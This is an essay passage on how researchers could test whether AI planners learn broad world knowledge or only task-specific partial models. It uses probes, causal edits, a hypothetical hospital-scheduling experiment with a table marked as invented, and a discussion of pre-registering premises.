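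Researchers could train a planner on one domain and then look for representations of people or institutions that nobody taught it. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's internal states. If the whole-world claim is right, these representations should become richer as the planner improves and help with questions unrelated to its task. If the partial-model view is right, probes should find only a few quantities that matter to the task.

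In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play a video game in which two players make soup in a shared kitchen, and rewarded it only for progress in making soup. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, and the agent could choose which of these jobs its partner did. Nobody told the agent how fast each partner was, but probes could read the speeds from its memory more accurately as the game went on. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent changed its partner's job.

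Agents that could not direct their partners stored much less about them than those that could, and even less than agents that had trained with only one partner. This supports the consequence version of the whole-world argument, because the agents learned most about their partners when they could use the information. But two speeds are a tiny model of a person, so the result also fits the partial-model view.

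Mon-Williams and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the agent used the stored speeds, because they did not alter them to see whether its orders changed. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers changed the internal state of a model that solves a Rubik's cube so that it represented a different arrangement. If the model then chose a good move for the false arrangement, it must have been using that representation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong also use their representations of the game.

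Researchers could change a hospital planner's internal estimate of a nurse's willingness to work weekends and see whether the nurse's shifts changed. The edit would have to be selective, because damaging the whole network would also alter the roster. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses this need for selectivity. Random edits of the same size would provide a comparison.

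A probe may also find a pattern in the data rather than knowledge of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that researchers do not always distinguish the two. For example, a probe for school holidays might succeed just by reading "August" from the date on each roster. Researchers could rule this out by testing the planner in a region with different holidays.

### Planners, predictors and rivals

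Comparing planners with predictors would show whether choosing actions requires wider knowledge than forecasting does. For example, one system could forecast how many nurses will miss work while another writes the roster. If the consequence version is right, the planner should represent more about the nurses than the predictor does. If the inference version is right, a good enough predictor should represent nearly as much without ever acting. On the partial-model view, both systems' models could remain narrow.

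The planner might learn more only because it sees better data. By trying unusual rosters, it finds out how nurses react to them, which a predictor trained on old records can't do. Researchers should train the predictor on the planner's records as well. Any remaining difference would more likely come from having to choose rosters. The soup-making agents that could not direct their partners are a partial precedent, but they still had to act in the kitchen themselves.

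Researchers could also compare domains with and without rivals who adapt. Suppose a planner buys surgical gloves for a hospital. In one version of the task, prices depend on the weather and factory breakdowns. In the other, suppliers also study the hospital's past orders and raise their prices when it is desperate. If the whole-world claim is right, planners should eventually need broad knowledge in both versions. If the partial-model view is right, they should need it mainly in the second, if at all, and a model of the suppliers might be enough even there.

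Adaptive suppliers also make the task harder and old data less useful, so a planner might do worse against them even if it has all the general knowledge it needs. To make the comparison fair, the researchers could change the weather patterns and breakdown rates in the first version often enough to make it equally difficult. They could then test whether information about law and psychology helps more in the version with adaptive suppliers.

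### A hospital scheduler at three levels of skill

A full experiment could combine several of these measurements by training planners to assign nurses to shifts and scoring them on how many shifts per 1,000 end up understaffed. Before training, the researchers would define the domain in writing as patient numbers, wards, required skills and contracted hours. They would exclude why nurses miss work or resign, and how labour rules change. A separate program would reject illegal rosters for every planner, so that none fails just because it can't look up the current rules.

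The researchers train planners at three levels of skill. They measure skill with scheduling puzzles where every nurse turns up, so the measure doesn't depend on the knowledge they are testing. At each level, half the planners also receive data on absences, shift swaps, school calendars and proposed regulations. The other half receive extra scheduling data instead, so that both halves get the same amount of data. The researchers do ten training runs for each combination of skill level and data type, then test the resulting 60 planners in hospitals that were not in the training data.

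The results in this table are invented. They show how many shifts per 1,000 might end up understaffed.

| Skill | With staff and regulation data | Without it: result favouring the whole-world claim | Without it: result favouring the partial-model view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Middle | 60 | 63 | 81 |
| High | 30 | 36 | 36 |

In the result that favours the whole-world claim, planners without the extra data do no worse than planners with it at low skill, but leave 5% more shifts understaffed at middle skill and 20% more at high skill. In the other result, the disadvantage falls from 60% to 35% to 20% as skill rises. The numbers for the most skilled planners are the same in both results, so a researcher who tested only those planners would learn that the extra data prevents six understaffed shifts per 1,000, but not whether the need for it grows or disappears as planners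 become more skilled.

The result also depends on how the disadvantage is measured. If the planners without the data left 120, 78 and 45 shifts understaffed, their disadvantage would fall from 20 shifts to 15 but rise from 20% to 50%. The percentage is more relevant to the whole-world claim because it shows that missing knowledge accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures.

A result that favours the partial-model view would still need checking, because the best planners might have inferred the nurses' habits from past staff shortages. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose changing an agent's circumstances in controlled ways, because agents with the same final score may succeed or fail for different reasons. The researchers could probe the planners for information about holidays and test them in a region where schools close in July instead of August.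 A planner that had only memorised an allowance for August would schedule too many nurses that month and too few in July.

The shrinking disadvantage would support the whole-world claim if a planner trained without the data used a representation of family life that also helped it predict restaurant bookings. If the researchers found that the planner only adjusted for August, that would support the partial-model view.

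A simulated hospital would be cheaper, but it would contain only the behaviour its programmers had thought of. If simulated nurses missed work for four reasons, a planner would have only those four to learn. Real records don't have this limitation, but they can't show how nurses would have reacted to a different roster. The final test would therefore have to take place in real hospitals, with a manager approving each roster for safety. The researchers would need to count the manager's corrections as failures, because otherwise the manager's knowledge would hide gaps in the planner's.

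### How each view can survive any result

If the disadvantage shrank, a defender of the whole-world claim could say that the planners were not yet strong enough. The claim doesn't specify a level of skill, so the defender could say this however strong the planners were. If the disadvantage grew, a defender of the partial-model view could say that the researchers had defined the domain too broadly. On this view, scoring the planners on staffed shifts made nurses' behaviour part of the job, and a planner that only had to produce efficient rosters would not need to understand it.

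Either reply might be correct, but people can decide after seeing the result whether to use it. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem in 2021 with Yudkowsky's older arguments about AI systems that improve themselves. Developers had since made great progress by using much more computing power instead. Yudkowsky thought his arguments could still be right about self-improvement, even though this other progress had come first. Ngo replied that the arguments also assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make them much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that people should learn to state such assumptions.

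For the hospital experiment, both sides could publish their premises before anyone trained a planner:

- **The boundary of the domain.** They would list which facts count as outside it. Judges who did not know which planner had failed would decide any unclear cases.
- **The level of skill.** Defenders of the whole-world claim might agree that the disadvantage must appear by the time a planner leaves half as many shifts understaffed as the best human schedulers. If it didn't, they would give up the claim for hospital scheduling at that level.
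- **The size of a partial model.** Defenders of the partial-model view would say how much outside knowledge a planner could need before its model stopped being small. They would also choose the unrelated questions that would show whether the model was general.
- **The measure.** Both sides would agree on the smallest difference that mattered and on what would count as an inconclusive result.

Hsu and Lu made some commitments of this kind. Before their main experiment, they fixed the comparison they would make and the direction that would support their hypothesis. They also agreed not to treat a result as showing no effect because its margin of error included zero. Under this rule, they could not conclude that the newest models lost nothing when the information was divided. The estimated loss was 11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the true loss could have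 been zero or as much as about 31 points.

Their commitments still left some room for judgement. They did not publish the rules beforehand, and after the first batch of trials they corrected eight of the 18 tasks and reran the affected trials. The corrections may have been justified, but outsiders have to trust that the first results did not influence the changes. Publishing the rules beforehand, and having someone who had not seen the results approve any corrections, would reduce this problem.

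Both sides would also have to name several domains in advance. Otherwise, either could dismiss an unwelcome result as peculiar to hospitals. If the whole-world claim applied only to unlimited skill, no test could refute it, but developers could not use it to predict when a real planner would acquire wider knowledge.
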